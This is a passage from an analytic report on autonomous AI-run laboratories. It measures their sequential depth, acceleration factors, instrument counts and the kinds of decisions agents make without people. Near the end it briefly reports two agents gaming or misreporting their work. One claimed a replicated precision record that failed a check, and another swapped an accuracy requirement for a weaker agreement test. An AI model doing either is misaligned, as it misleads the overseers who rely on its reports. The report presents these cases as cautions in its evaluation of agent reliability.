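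The evidence that later rounds used earlier results is stronger here than in the GPT-5 campaign. Each round added one mutation to variants from the round before, so the fourth-round enzymes carried mutations chosen in earlier rounds. In the third round for one enzyme, Singh and colleagues compared the regression model with the obvious human strategy of adding a third mutation to the best double mutant. Only four of the 36 variants made that way were significantly better than the best single mutant, compared with 74 of the 90 the model picked.

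The best variants became more active in every round. In the screening test, those of the first enzyme reached 2.1, 3, 4.3 and 5.1 times the activity of the natural version, and those of the second reached 2.6, 7.5, 9 and 11.1 times. Together the two campaigns tested 894 variants, but their combined depth was still four because results from one enzyme were not used to design variants of the other.

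*Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, a 2026 review, describes a similar laboratory in which agents turned plain-language instructions into protocols for the machines. The laboratory completed three autonomous rounds on an enzyme used in DNA sequencing, and the share of successful variants rose from about 60% to 65% and then 70%. Its depth is one less than that of the Illinois campaigns, even though language models did more of the work.

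The CRESt platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched for a fuel-cell catalyst. Over three months it explored more than 900 chemistries in 3,500 tests, or about four per chemistry, according to MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments*. The best catalyst delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

CRESt divides the planning between two kinds of model. Models first use the scientific literature to represent each possible recipe, which narrows the search to the differences most likely to matter. Bayesian optimisation then chooses experiments within that smaller space, and a language model uses the results and people's comments to help redraw it. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, by comparison, might only vary the proportions of a few elements that someone has picked in advance. People still did most of the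 debugging in CRESt.

MIT News does not give the number of rounds CRESt ran. The campaign's sequential depth would be about 900 if CRESt tested its chemistries one at a time, but about nine if it tested them in batches of 100. The campaign can therefore go on a chart of experiment counts but not on one of sequential depth.

Small campaigns can be deeper than large ones. In Möller and colleagues' flow-chemistry campaign, the optimiser picked 17 valid experiments one at a time after the starting batch, giving a depth of about 18. That is three times the depth of the GPT-5 campaign, which used more than a thousand times as many mixtures.

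### Throughput without much planning

*Agentic Robotic Boxes for Perovskite Solar Cell Fabrication with Recipe Language Model* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest total in these campaigns, 50,764 solar cells made and tested by 11 connected robotic enclosures. The group, led from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, generated the recipes with a language model that it had trained on more than 60,000 studies of such cells and kept training on the robots' results. The best cell converted 27.0% of the light's energy into electricity, with a certified figure of 26.5%.

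The system made its first 7,680 cells without its reasoning and optimisation components. It mostly reproduced published experiments and tried initial recipes extrapolated from earlier data, and no cell reached 18%. These cells outnumber the Liverpool mobile robot's 688 experiments by 11 to one, although the system had little ability to plan.

Chen and colleagues divide the work into four stages, separated by changes to the system and to the choices open to it. A stage could include any number of redesigns, so it can't be counted as one round, and the main text gives neither the number of rounds nor the campaign's duration. The number of adjustable variables rose from 15 in the first stage to 46 in the second and 88 in the last two. Efficiency rose at the same time, to about 23%, then 25.6% and finally 27.0%. As in the GPT-5 campaign, the planner may have improved, but it also had better materials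 to choose from.

| Campaign | Experiments | Rounds | Duration | What chose the designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates | 6 | 6 months | GPT-5, with some selection by the team |
| CRESt | 900+ chemistries, 3,500 tests | Not stated | 3 months | Bayesian optimisation in a space that a language model helped define |
| Illinois, two enzymes | 446 and 448 variants | 4 each | About 4 weeks | Protein models, then regression |
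| Hong Kong | 50,764 solar cells | Not stated | Not stated | A language model trained on recipes |

Some laboratories have far higher throughput without any agent. The drug company Recursion says it can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. At that rate, it would need less than three hours to match the number of mixtures GPT-5 designed. But if people chose all of a week's experiments in advance, the sequential depth would be one, because none of those experiments would build on another's result.

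### Why more hardware adds little depth

Suppose a campaign lasts T days, each round takes t days, and each round contains w experiments. The greatest possible depth is T/t, and the total number of experiments is w × T/t. Parallel hardware mainly increases w, whereas depth increases only if the rounds get shorter.

More hardware can shorten rounds up to a point, because part of each round is spent queuing. For example, a laboratory that handles ten plates a day and must incubate each plate for one day needs 11 days for a round of 100 plates, so it can complete 16 rounds in 180 days. With ten times as much equipment, a round takes two days and the laboratory can complete 90. With a hundred times as much, it can complete 163. No amount of equipment would allow more than 180, because every round includes a day of incubation. If the laboratory instead used the hundredfold equipment to run larger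 batches, it could run a hundred times as many experiments in the same 16 rounds, with no extra depth.

The GPT-5 campaign reached a depth of six, far below the limit set by incubation time. Its reactions usually incubated for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the shared laboratory was busy. Six months is long enough for about 145 successive 30-hour incubations. With three or four plates in each, the campaign could in principle have reached a depth of 145 using the same 480 plates.

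Reagent preparation, the queue for shared equipment and the team's own improvements presumably took up much of the remaining time, though Smith and colleagues give no breakdown. The first three steps averaged about 40 days each and the last three about 20, with almost the same number of plates in each half. Even the later steps took many times longer than the reactions.

More rounds of smaller batches would not necessarily have been better. The planner would have had less data in each round to separate real effects from noise, and people would have had to load the machines many more times. But when experiments are designed as a batch, a mistake can affect all of them before any result reveals it. Every well on one of GPT-5's plates, for example, contained only two ingredients because of a unit conversion error.

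Laboratories can also use the waiting time to run a second, independent chain of experiments, which doubles the number of experiments without lengthening the longest chain. METR, which measures the task horizons of software agents, makes a similar allowance for work that splits into independent pieces.

The speed of the experiments therefore strongly affects any comparison of depth. QuEra's laser tests took seconds, while the enzyme rounds at Illinois took a week. If a laboratory moved from enzymes to lasers, its depth could rise a hundredfold with the same planner. Growth in depth is informative only if the experiments are similar or the campaign report also gives the shortest possible time for a round.

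### What the acceleration factor captures

Researchers who build self-driving laboratories have their own measure of progress, the acceleration factor. It compares a planner with a simpler way of choosing experiments, such as picking them at random:

acceleration factor = experiments the simpler method needs / experiments the planner needs

A planner's speedup factor is the number of experiments random choice needs to first reach a chosen target, divided by the number the planner needs. If random choice needs 300 experiments to reach a 60% yield and the planner needs 50, the factor is six. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median factor in the literature is also six, with values from 1.3 to 100. The factor tended to be higher in problems with more adjustable variables, where random choice wastes more experiments.

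Unlike a raw count, the acceleration factor does not rise when a laboratory runs more experiments than necessary. But it doesn't measure time. Suppose the 300 random experiments all run in parallel in one day, while the planner's 50 run one after another and take a day each. The planner has an acceleration factor of six but finishes 49 days after the random search. The factor also doesn't count how often people had to help. It usually leaves out the experiments needed to set up the laboratory and decide which conditions to search, which Adesiji and colleagues say can be a substantial amount of work.

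The result depends heavily on the target. When Gongora and colleagues searched for tough mechanical structures, the factor was 18 if the target was the best result from a grid of 600 designs, and 56 if it was the planner's best result within a time budget. Shields and colleagues compared an optimiser with 50 expert chemists. After five experiments the chemists' yields were 15% higher, but by the fifteenth the optimiser was ahead on average. The optimiser would therefore have looked faster than the chemists with an ambitious target, but slower with a modest one.

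The result depends just as much on what the optimiser is compared with. The value of 100 came from a simulation based on earlier experimental data, in which the optimiser took 100 steps to match what random choice achieved in 10,000. One of the two values of 1.3 came from a comparison with human experts, who needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, while the optimiser needed ten. Most published comparisons use existing data instead of running a second physical campaign, so they test the planner but not the laboratory.

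Very large campaigns also reduce the advantage of choosing experiments well. Adesiji and colleagues compared a planner's best result with the best result from random choice after the same number of experiments. The planner's advantage peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable variable, then shrank as random choice caught up. If the same pattern held for a mixture with 50 adjustable ingredients, the peak would come by 1,000 experiments. The GPT-5 campaign ran almost 30 times that many.

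Nobody can calculate an acceleration factor for that campaign, because no other planner worked with the same equipment and materials. Jewett's group set the earlier record with 1,231 mixtures, by Buntz's count, while GPT-5 tested about 12,700 before the step in which it first beat that record in plates. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 0.1, which would make GPT-5 ten times slower than the people it beat. That comparison would be unfair because GPT-5 began with no example mixtures, although it had also read the record-holders' paper by the time it beat their record. The team could have made a fair comparison by giving ten of the 128 plates in Step 5, just 8%, to a Bayesian optimiser with the same data and ingredients.

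## How many instruments can one system coordinate?

The instrument count is the number of device types a system controls, each with its own commands, faults and way of holding a sample. In 2023, Coscientist controlled at most two types in any one experiment. In 2026, press accounts reported a count above 20 for AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai.

### Coscientist and the people who carried its plates

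*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system that gave GPT-4 four commands for searching the web, running Python code, looking up documentation and running experiments. Its main hardware was a benchtop liquid handler, a robot that pipettes liquids between wells. Coscientist first wrote programs that drew coloured patterns on a plate, then set up two well-known reactions using a heater-shaker module attached to the robot. Its first program for the reactions used the wrong command name for the heater-shaker, so Coscientist consulted the manual and corrected it.

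Another test added a plate reader. Coscientist had to use the reader's measurements to work out which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid. It succeeded after a hint to think about how colours absorb light. Coscientist also wrote code that a commercial cloud laboratory ran on a liquid chromatograph, although the facility's software chose most of the settings.

The tests involved four types of device in total. Stoughton reports in *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner* that people moved the plates by hand and a researcher analysed the reaction products. The system designed the procedure in less than four minutes. The paper's main text does not count the steps in a run, so Coscientist gives a baseline for the number of instruments but not for the number of operations.

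### Higher counts without a language model

Laboratories without language-model agents had already coordinated more equipment than this. *An all-round AI-Chemist with a scientific mind* (2022) describes a mobile robot that served 14 workstations, where it made materials, characterised them and tested their performance. The system used machine learning and Bayesian optimisation to analyse the results and suggest what to try next.

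Berkeley's A-Lab is a useful midpoint. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that schedules the lab's work, which had by then handled about 3,500 samples over 18 months. It managed 28 devices of 16 types, though some of the listed devices exist only in software. People configured every task before an experiment began, so the count of 16 describes the laboratory and its scheduler. No agent decided which instruments to use.

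Language-model agents were starting to operate such laboratories in the same year. *A multi-agent-driven robotic AI chemist enabling autonomous chemical research on demand* (2024) presents ChemAgents, in which a "task manager" agent directs four others that read literature, design experiments, run computations and operate robots. The agents had a library of existing protocols and completed six tasks of varying difficulty. AutoDNA has a similar hierarchy.

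### AutoDNA's 11,382 operations

Wu and colleagues described AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. A user types a request in ordinary language, and a planner agent calls on specialist agents to search the literature, manage reagents, design the experiment, write code and control the hardware.

The fullest press account is *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网). Its headline combines the number of instrument types on the whole platform (more than 20) with the number of steps in a single run (more than 11,000). In that run, AutoDNA performed 11,382 steps, each one hardware operation, while storing digital information in DNA and reading it back.

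The run lasted about 203.5 hours, or eight and a half days, which is close to the Liverpool robot's eight days in 2020. On average, AutoDNA carried out one operation every 64 seconds.

Most of those operations were probably repeats, because DNA synthesis builds strands one base at a time, repeating the same short cycle. A loop of 20 commands that runs 500 times produces 10,000 operations, but an agent has to plan only the 20 commands. Neither Sina nor *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), an article for China Science Daily, gives the number of operations that came from one plan or the number of instrument types used in this run.

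AutoDNA synthesised and sequenced 78 strands, and the original data came back intact, which was the measure of success. This is a good end-to-end test because a lost sample or a mixed-up plate could have ruined the result. However, DNA storage schemes usually include redundancy that corrects errors, so perfect recovery doesn't mean that all 11,382 operations worked. In separate demonstrations, AutoDNA matched human experts' synthesis yields and cut the time for several simultaneous experiments to about a third.

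People regularly cleared waste during the long run, and refilled reagents and consumables when the system prompted them, so the unattended time was shorter than 203.5 hours. The press accounts do not include how often anyone came in.

Drawing on the paper, Turner (2026) adds in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, interpreted some of the results and helped with a few equipment failures. Turner doesn't say when the failures happened. If three of them had occurred during the long run, about one operation in 3,800 would have needed human help. At that rate, another run of the same length would have a 5% chance of finishing without help.

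### Drivers, schedulers and checks

The number of instruments an agent can use depends heavily on the software between the agent and the machines. Drivers, the lowest level of this software, translate general commands into the ones a particular device accepts. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of centrifuges. Some take a speed in revolutions per minute and others take the force on the sample, and converting between the two depends on the rotor. Devices also differ in how they report progress. Some can signal that an operation has finished, while others return as soon as they accept a command, so the program has to find out when it is safe to continue.

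*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) reports that most instruments still ship without a standard control interface, and that adding drivers later is labour-intensive. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 16 device types at the A-Lab needed its own hand-coded adapter.

Without a shared standard, n agent systems that each need access to m instruments require n × m adapters. A shared standard reduces this to n + m, because each system and each instrument connects to the standard once. Five agent systems and 20 instruments would need 25 adapters instead of 100.

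SiLA 2, the most mature open standard for laboratory devices, lets software find an instrument on the network and read a list of the commands it accepts. Zhu and colleagues object that it was designed for programs whose commands are already chosen. It has no way to describe an instrument's physical safety limits or to reserve the instrument for one user. Their Lab Agent Protocol would add both, but in June 2026 it was only a design.

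AutoDNA reads instrument manuals and reduces each device to a few "atomic services" described in plain language, which its agents can call from code. A pipetting device, for example, offers "transfer" and "mix".

A scheduler stops experiments from competing for the same equipment. When the A-Lab heats samples, the heating task reserves a furnace and then requests the robot arm to load it. The task releases the arm for other tasks while the furnace runs, then requests it again to unload the samples. AutoDNA's scheduler can also replace a busy instrument with another that does the same job and adjust the control code to match.

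Coordinating instruments does not require a language model. A laboratory with a good scheduler could coordinate 20 instruments for a plan written by a student. An agent can be added to such a system, as in *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), where it writes and monitors protocols that existing orchestration software runs.

Validation checks catch some of the mistakes that can occur when more devices have to work in sequence. AutoDNA runs the code it generates in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes, container positions and instrument settings. In one case, the simulation showed that the code would have measured a sample's fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument.

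Coordinating instruments depends partly on physical compatibility. Standard microplates all have a footprint of 127.76 by 85.48 millimetres, so they can pass between liquid handlers, centrifuges and readers from different manufacturers. If the instruments held their samples in different containers, a robot arm would struggle to move samples between them, however good the software.

### The Model Hardware Standard

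Anthropic began work on its Model Hardware Standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, and released a research preview in August 2026. The standard gives each device a driver built from simple commands such as "read" and "write". Owners can use ordinary language to add facts that software couldn't discover, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device measures, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

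An agent can send commands one at a time or combine them in a program that runs several devices without pausing for further output from the model. QuEra's laser script ran this way.

According to Anthropic, the standard cuts the time needed to integrate equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Janelia scientist Arco Bast, who says that custom connections for a complicated experiment take weeks of work. Janelia helped develop the standard, so the integration times with and without it both come from its developers. The claim is plausible for devices that already have a programmable interface, which the standard requires. It does not cover the time needed to buy or install an instrument, or to troubleshoot problems such as foaming samples.

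The early projects were small. Genentech's protein test used a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. Carnegie Mellon's experiments used the same three types plus cameras, connected to three computers with incompatible interfaces, and ran about three times faster than before. At Janelia, the standard unified a microscope rig that had needed seven vendors' programs. These laboratories mostly gained time and convenience. They coordinated fewer instruments than the A-Lab did in 2024, although cheaper integration could raise their counts later.

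### A laboratory that builds some of itself

Agents can also do part of the integration work. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a system at the University of Toronto that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A researcher supplies a goal, photographs of the laboratory, the names of its devices and any existing control interfaces. The system builds a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory, and uses it to plan the robots' movements. It then refines delicate actions on the real equipment using cameras and force sensors.

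In the main physical experiment, the system coordinated a liquid handler, a robotic arm on a rail, a plate sealer and a plate reader. It sent 236 commands to the liquid handler to fill a 96-well plate. The arm then moved the plate to the sealer and then to the reader in 19 stages, and the reader monitored the plate for eight hours. A person had approved the plan, and people had prepared the starting solutions by hand.

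The instruments were already in the room, so "self-building" mostly refers to software and robot skills. The system made one piece of hardware, a small holder for sample vials, which it designed, 3D-printed and installed with a robotic arm. The larger demonstrations, in which a mobile robot connected separate workstations or took a sample to another floor by lift, were only simulated.

The most relevant result for the instrument count involved a robot arm loading a chromatograph made for manual loading. The arm had to release a spring-loaded catch, pull out a drawer and place a plate with sub-millimetre accuracy, and the finished routine took 32 actions. Robots with such skills could use equipment not designed for automation, though each new instrument might need its own period of trial and error.

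Deliberating over every movement was too slow for the chemistry, so the system saved the agent's successful sequences as fixed scripts. On a normal run, these scripts run without the language model and hand control back to it only when something unexpected happens.

The Toronto work also gives some idea of how long integration takes. The system took about 90 minutes to build a digital twin and a model of 28 fluid channels for an existing flow-chemistry platform. It worked from the platform's published description and supporting files, and an operator later helped determine how deep a needle should go. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell success from failure. Better drivers would solve this only if the devices also had sensors that could detect the fault.

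### Available, used or planned

An instrument count can mean the number of device types available to a system, the number it uses in one campaign, or the number whose use the agent planned. These counts can differ greatly.

| System | Types available | Types used in one run | Who planned their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Chemist, 2022 | 14 workstations | Up to 14 workstations | Planning software, with no language-model agent |
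| Coscientist, 2023 | 4 | 2 | GPT-4, from a short list that people supplied |
| A-Lab, 2024 | 16 | Depends on the workflow | People, who configured the tasks in advance |
| AutoDNA, 2026 | More than 20 | Not stated | Agents, but the extent is not stated |
| Toronto, 2026 | At least 5 | 4 | GPT-6 Astra, with human approval |

The apparent growth depends on which earlier system is the baseline. AutoDNA has more than five times as many instrument types available as Coscientist had, but only about one and a half times as many as the AI-Chemist had workstations. The second comparison is rough because one workstation can contain several instruments. Much of the apparent growth since 2023 comes from connecting language models to the kind of laboratory that already existed.

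The number of available instruments can also jump without any change in the agent. Coscientist had documentation for all of the cloud laboratory's experiment functions, but the test there ran only one. Zhu and colleagues describe an AI-managed search for laser materials across laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka. Adding up the equipment at all five sites would give a large total, even if none of the laboratories had become more capable.

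Counting just the instruments used in a campaign removes only some of this inflation. In the GPT-5 protein campaign, Ginkgo's staff wrote the machines' protocols, so the instruments would count as used but not as planned by the agent.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly distinguish giving an agent more tools from improving its choice of actions. They reviewed work up to August 2026 and found better evidence that agents' access to tools had expanded than that agents could complete tasks reliably. AutoDNA's later long run is an achievement, but it is only one run.

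The planned count is the most informative of the three for judging an agent, and it would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give an agent a goal and access to more instruments than the goal requires, record which ones it chose and in what order, and then disable one of those it chose. If the agent found a different kind of measurement that answered the same question, it would have shown that it understood what the instrument was for, whereas a switch from one plate reader to an identical one might have been made by the scheduler.

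Operation counts need similar care. Toronto's 236 commands include some that only set a flow rate, while one stage of plate handling can involve several arm movements. A "transfer" on a liquid handler could count as one operation, or as four if picking up a tip, drawing liquid, dispensing it and discarding the tip are counted separately. AutoDNA's 11,382 operations can't be compared with Toronto's figures until both laboratories use the same unit and report how many operations were distinct.

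## Which decisions do agents make without a person?

Branching decisions, the fourth proxy, are closer to what people usually mean by autonomy than hours, experiments or instruments. But a single total is not very informative, because it counts choosing a temperature the same as choosing a research question.

### Five kinds of decision

It helps to sort the decisions by what they change:

- the settings of the next experiment, such as its temperature or the proportions of a mixture
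- the protocol, meaning how the laboratory carries out or measures an experiment
- the response to a fault, such as whether to retry, repair or stop
- the validity of a result, such as whether to discard a reading or call a whole run inconclusive
- the question under study.

The line between changing settings and changing protocol isn't perfectly sharp. *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that measured how a magnetic compound conducts electricity. Its first survey took 85 points per sweep of the magnetic field. The agent then switched to 25 points with six repeats each, for 150 readings over the same range. This changed some settings, but it fits better under protocol because the agent gave up detail to gain precision. A researcher chose the lowest temperature, and people swapped the samples.

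Counting all five kinds of decision equally gives misleading results, because an optimiser can make thousands of settings decisions in one campaign. Suppose it chooses 1,000 sets of conditions, while people make five decisions about the protocol and the question. Li and colleagues' ratio of human gates to consequential decisions would be 5/1,005, or about 0.5%, if every choice of conditions counted as consequential, and 100% if only the other five decisions did. In the GPT-5 protein campaign, the model's thousands of mixtures would far outnumber the few changes that people made between rounds.

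Counting the five kinds of decision separately is more useful than calculating a weighted total, because there is no good way to determine how many choices of temperature setting equal one change of research question.

People can also restrict an agent to certain kinds of decision in advance. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (2026), agents choose the next measurement and process the data over several days without human help. But they can access the hardware only through a fixed script that they have no authority to change.

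### The diamond study

Agents made all five kinds of decision in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Institute of Science Tokyo. The experiments used a diamond containing tiny defects, whose quantum spins respond to microwave pulses and can be read from the light the defects give off. Several agents proposed research questions, and a "principal investigator" agent chose among the questions and judged the results. An experimentalist agent wrote the control software and ran the measurements, while a manager agent relayed documents and helped with planning.

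Choosing a question took about 30 hours. The principal investigator rejected 75 proposals because they were already known, illogical, insignificant or untestable. The same few ideas accounted for 52 of 56 fresh proposals. After the manager told the proposers to avoid those ideas, the next nine proposals included seven new directions. The chosen question was a reworked version of a proposal that the principal investigator had rejected.

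The question was how many calibration measurements are needed to predict how all the spins together will respond to any sequence of up to L pulses. The winning proposal showed that 8L² + 6L + 1 would be enough. The principal investigator then proved that L² + 1 are necessary and sufficient, provided that each spin's pulse errors stay the same throughout a sequence. This reduced the number from 91 to 10 for sequences of up to three pulses.

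The principal investigator agent rejected the first plan for an experiment because ordinary interpolation between the calibration points could have predicted the same results as the new law. It devised an experiment for which the two methods made different predictions. Before any measurements began, it also set ten accuracy criteria, a set of controls, and rules for calling the outcome supportive, contradictory or inconclusive.

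The first main run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two controls, which checked that shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount left the signal unchanged. The experimentalist found that the signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning and jumped by another 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the room lights. The run alternated between two control programs every ten minutes, so the programs sampled the drifting signal at different times, and readings that should have matched did not. Switching on the lights may strictly count as an intervention, since it helped to change the campaign's course.

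After the principal investigator called the run inconclusive, the agents changed the protocol but kept the criteria. Alternating every 30 seconds still failed the controls, but switching phases within a single program passed them. A new six-hour run met every criterion. The combined test signal was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot, compared with predictions of 39.7 ± 1.3 from the law and zero from interpolation.

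The agents solved a problem they had partly caused. The original plan was to randomise the measurements in 66-second cycles, but the manager and the principal investigator had replaced it with the ten-minute alternation.

The agents chose the research question themselves, within limits set by the apparatus and their instructions. People built the apparatus, described it to the agents and set the voltage and power limits that a separate safety agent enforced. Each role had its own instructions, and the proposers, for instance, had to find a question in information science that depended on physics and that the apparatus could test, while avoiding ideas from earlier projects.

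An auditor could count the 75 rejections and one acceptance as 76 decisions, as one decision per batch of proposals, or as a single choice of question, so the number of decisions is still unclear. Researchers who publish such counts need to specify which unit they use.

### Google's wet-laboratory prototype

*Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (Google Research, October 2026) presents a prototype in which people made more of the decisions. Two papers describe the prototype, one on designing molecules and the other on running laboratory robots.

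In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a chosen protein. One target was myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. The campaign had three main rounds, each with between about 640 and 1,450 designs.

Controls showed that the apparent increase in myoglobin-binding strands in the second round was not progress. Of the 89 strands that bound myoglobin in the controlled comparison, 72 had not been designed for it. Strands designed for something else bound it more often (13.9%) than strands designed for it (9.3%). An analyst agent examined the sequencing counts and found that 97% of these unwanted binders shared one kind of folded structure, which stuck to many surfaces indiscriminately.

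For the third round, the agents moved 72% of the new myoglobin designs to other structures. The share of new designs that bound myoglobin, after correction for background sticking, rose from 3.7% to 33.5%.

The rise doesn't show how much the agents' reasoning contributed. The campaign had no comparison group that designed without feedback, as Cutts and colleagues acknowledge, and they replaced the design system after the first round. A comparison within the third round supports the diagnosis better. About 45% of the designs with other structures bound myoglobin, compared with fewer than 3% of those that kept the suspect structure. An ordinary optimiser given the corrected results might also have abandoned that structure.

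The agents also decided which results to trust. A background correction that worked for myoglobin would have created false positives for the second target, so the analyst agent proposed a different filter for that target.

People made all the decisions about the assay protocol. The agents suggested many changes to the washing, solutions and timing, but people kept the assay conditions the same in every round so that they could measure how much the designs improved. People also chose the targets and did all the bench work.

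Accounts differ on whether people reviewed the designs. Cutts and colleagues report that they ordered the DNA without manually curating individual sequences. According to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), Google emphasised that researchers still review sequences, check protocols and supervise the robots. Both could be true if somebody checked the orders without editing them, or if the reviews applied to other parts of the prototype, but the paper by Cutts and colleagues is the better guide to this campaign. The difference affects the count because a required review is a human gate even if nobody ever rejects anything.

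The second paper used only food dyes and water to test how agents handle faults. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Google's Gemini 4 a liquid-handling robot and a simulation that tracked the contents of every container. The simulation checked each set of commands before the robot ran it. It once stopped an agent from lowering eight pipette tips, which together spanned 72.0 millimetres, into a trough 71.2 millimetres long.

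The human role varied between the three tests. In the first, an agent noticed that its dilutions were wrong and blamed poor mixing. The operator found the full cause by watching the video. The robot was working too close to the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected and some tips pressed against the floor. The agent then changed the protocol.

In the second test, the agent worked out for itself why one of the robot's eight pipetting channels seemed to deliver about 28% too little dye. That channel had stayed dry while the other seven mixed the stock, so the agent repeated the procedure with a different channel left dry, and the apparent shortfall moved to that channel. The dry channel had been delivering the correct amount, and the other seven were delivering too much because dye clung to the inside of their tips. The operator decided only which of the system's limitations the agent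 should accept and which it should try to overcome.

In the third test, unsupervised agents had to identify the dyes in unknown mixtures using a camera and a fixed supply of wells and tips. One agent's error score rose from 247 to 307 over four cycles, so its extra decisions made the answer worse. But it worked out that strong colours saturated the camera and that small volumes were unreliable, and recorded this for its successor. The successor scored 58 on a new set of mixtures. Easier mixtures probably don't explain the improvement, since agents restricted to a single cycle did slightly worse on the second set. However, each score comes from one run.

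### Yeast, and a headline about Gemini

Eve, a robot scientist that Ross King originally developed for drug discovery, now uses language models and automated reasoning at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers gave Eve information on brewer's yeast, including its genome, its metabolism and earlier studies. Eve then identified questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and refined its understanding.

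The system covers more of the scientific process than the aptamer campaign did, because it proposes questions as well as designs. King says people are still essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics. The university's account describes the kinds of decision involved, but Wik doesn't report how many recommendations the system made or how many of them people rejected.

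Press coverage often fails to distinguish automation from autonomy. 机器之心's *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (roughly, "Wow! AI has started doing experiments itself", 2026) covers a Google paper from August on using Gemini in real experiments. The article opens with the Red Queen, an AI in *Resident Evil* that runs the doors, cameras and ventilation of an underground laboratory while human scientists do the research. The Red Queen would get a high instrument count even though it makes no decisions about the research.

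*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats physical validation as a third responsibility, separate from proposing experiments and carrying them out. In one of its examples, Google's Co-Scientist suggested drugs for a type of leukaemia, and expert scientists decided which suggestions to prioritise and guided the laboratory work.

| | Diamond study | Google's aptamers | Google's dye tests | Chalmers yeast system |
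|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Agents | Agents | Agents | AI recommends |
| Protocol | Agents | People, after agents' suggestions | Agents, with some human guidance | Not stated |
| Response to faults | Agents | Agents for designs, people at the bench | Agents, with human help in one test | Not stated |
| Validity of results | Agents, by rules fixed in advance | Agents | Agents | AI evaluates outcomes |
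| Question | Agents, within a brief | People | People | AI proposes, people set priorities |

### Judgement, or choices within limits?

Mansouri and colleagues argue that their agents showed conceptual insight and reliable scientific judgement. The best evidence is that the agents set aside their first run even though it agreed with their own theory on all ten accuracy criteria. They could instead have weakened the controls or explained the failures away.

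However, the verdict itself took little judgement, because the rules classed any run that failed a control as inconclusive. A few lines of code could have applied them. An agent made more impressive decisions before the verdict, when it wrote those rules, and afterwards, when it traced the failure to drift and changed the schedule but not the thresholds.

One study is also limited evidence for calling agents "reliable", and other agents have made the kinds of mistakes that the diamond agents avoided. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes an agent that ran a precision measurement for more than 15 hours and claimed to have replicated its record. The claim failed a check because, of ten experiments at identical settings, only the record one reached the theoretical limit of precision. In a computational task in *Into the Unknown* (2026), an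 agent had to find out how many measurements it needed for a given accuracy. It replaced the accuracy requirement with a requirement that results agree closely, which is weaker because results can agree and all be wrong.

Agents also have trouble choosing the right next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records that existed at 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, then graded their choices against criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it unprompted. The scoring may undervalue good choices that the laboratory didn't think of.

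Some researchers would leave the main choices with people. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) describes scientists choosing the experiments while AI tracks which hypothesis each result bears on. She considers the evidence for closed loops in biomedicine to be still often anecdotal. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) points to silent failures, contamination and mixed-up samples. An agent can't reject a bad result if nothing in its data looks wrong.

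Agents may still exercise judgement when people set the limits, since human scientists also work with the equipment they have, on topics that somebody will fund. The case for judgement depends on how much the limits leave the agents to decide. In the aptamer campaign, people fixed the target and the assay, including the controls that exposed the false lead. The agents interpreted the failure and redesigned around it. In the diamond study, the agents had to find the question, work out the answer and design the test, so the case for scientific judgement is much stronger. But it rests on one successful investigation, and nobody knows how many others would have gone wrong.

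### How an outsider could check

An auditor needs a log that records, for each decision, the time, the evidence available, the options considered, the action taken, and who proposed and approved it. It should also record whether anyone rejected or changed a proposal. If a person approved 100 proposals in a row without changing any, the log would show 100 human approvals but no evidence that the person had influenced the campaign.

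Google's dye tests have part of such a log. The system records the state of every container, timed video, and a line-by-line account that links the agent's code to what the robot did. An auditor could use these records to reconstruct the physical events, but would also need the messages between agents and people to work out who made a decision.

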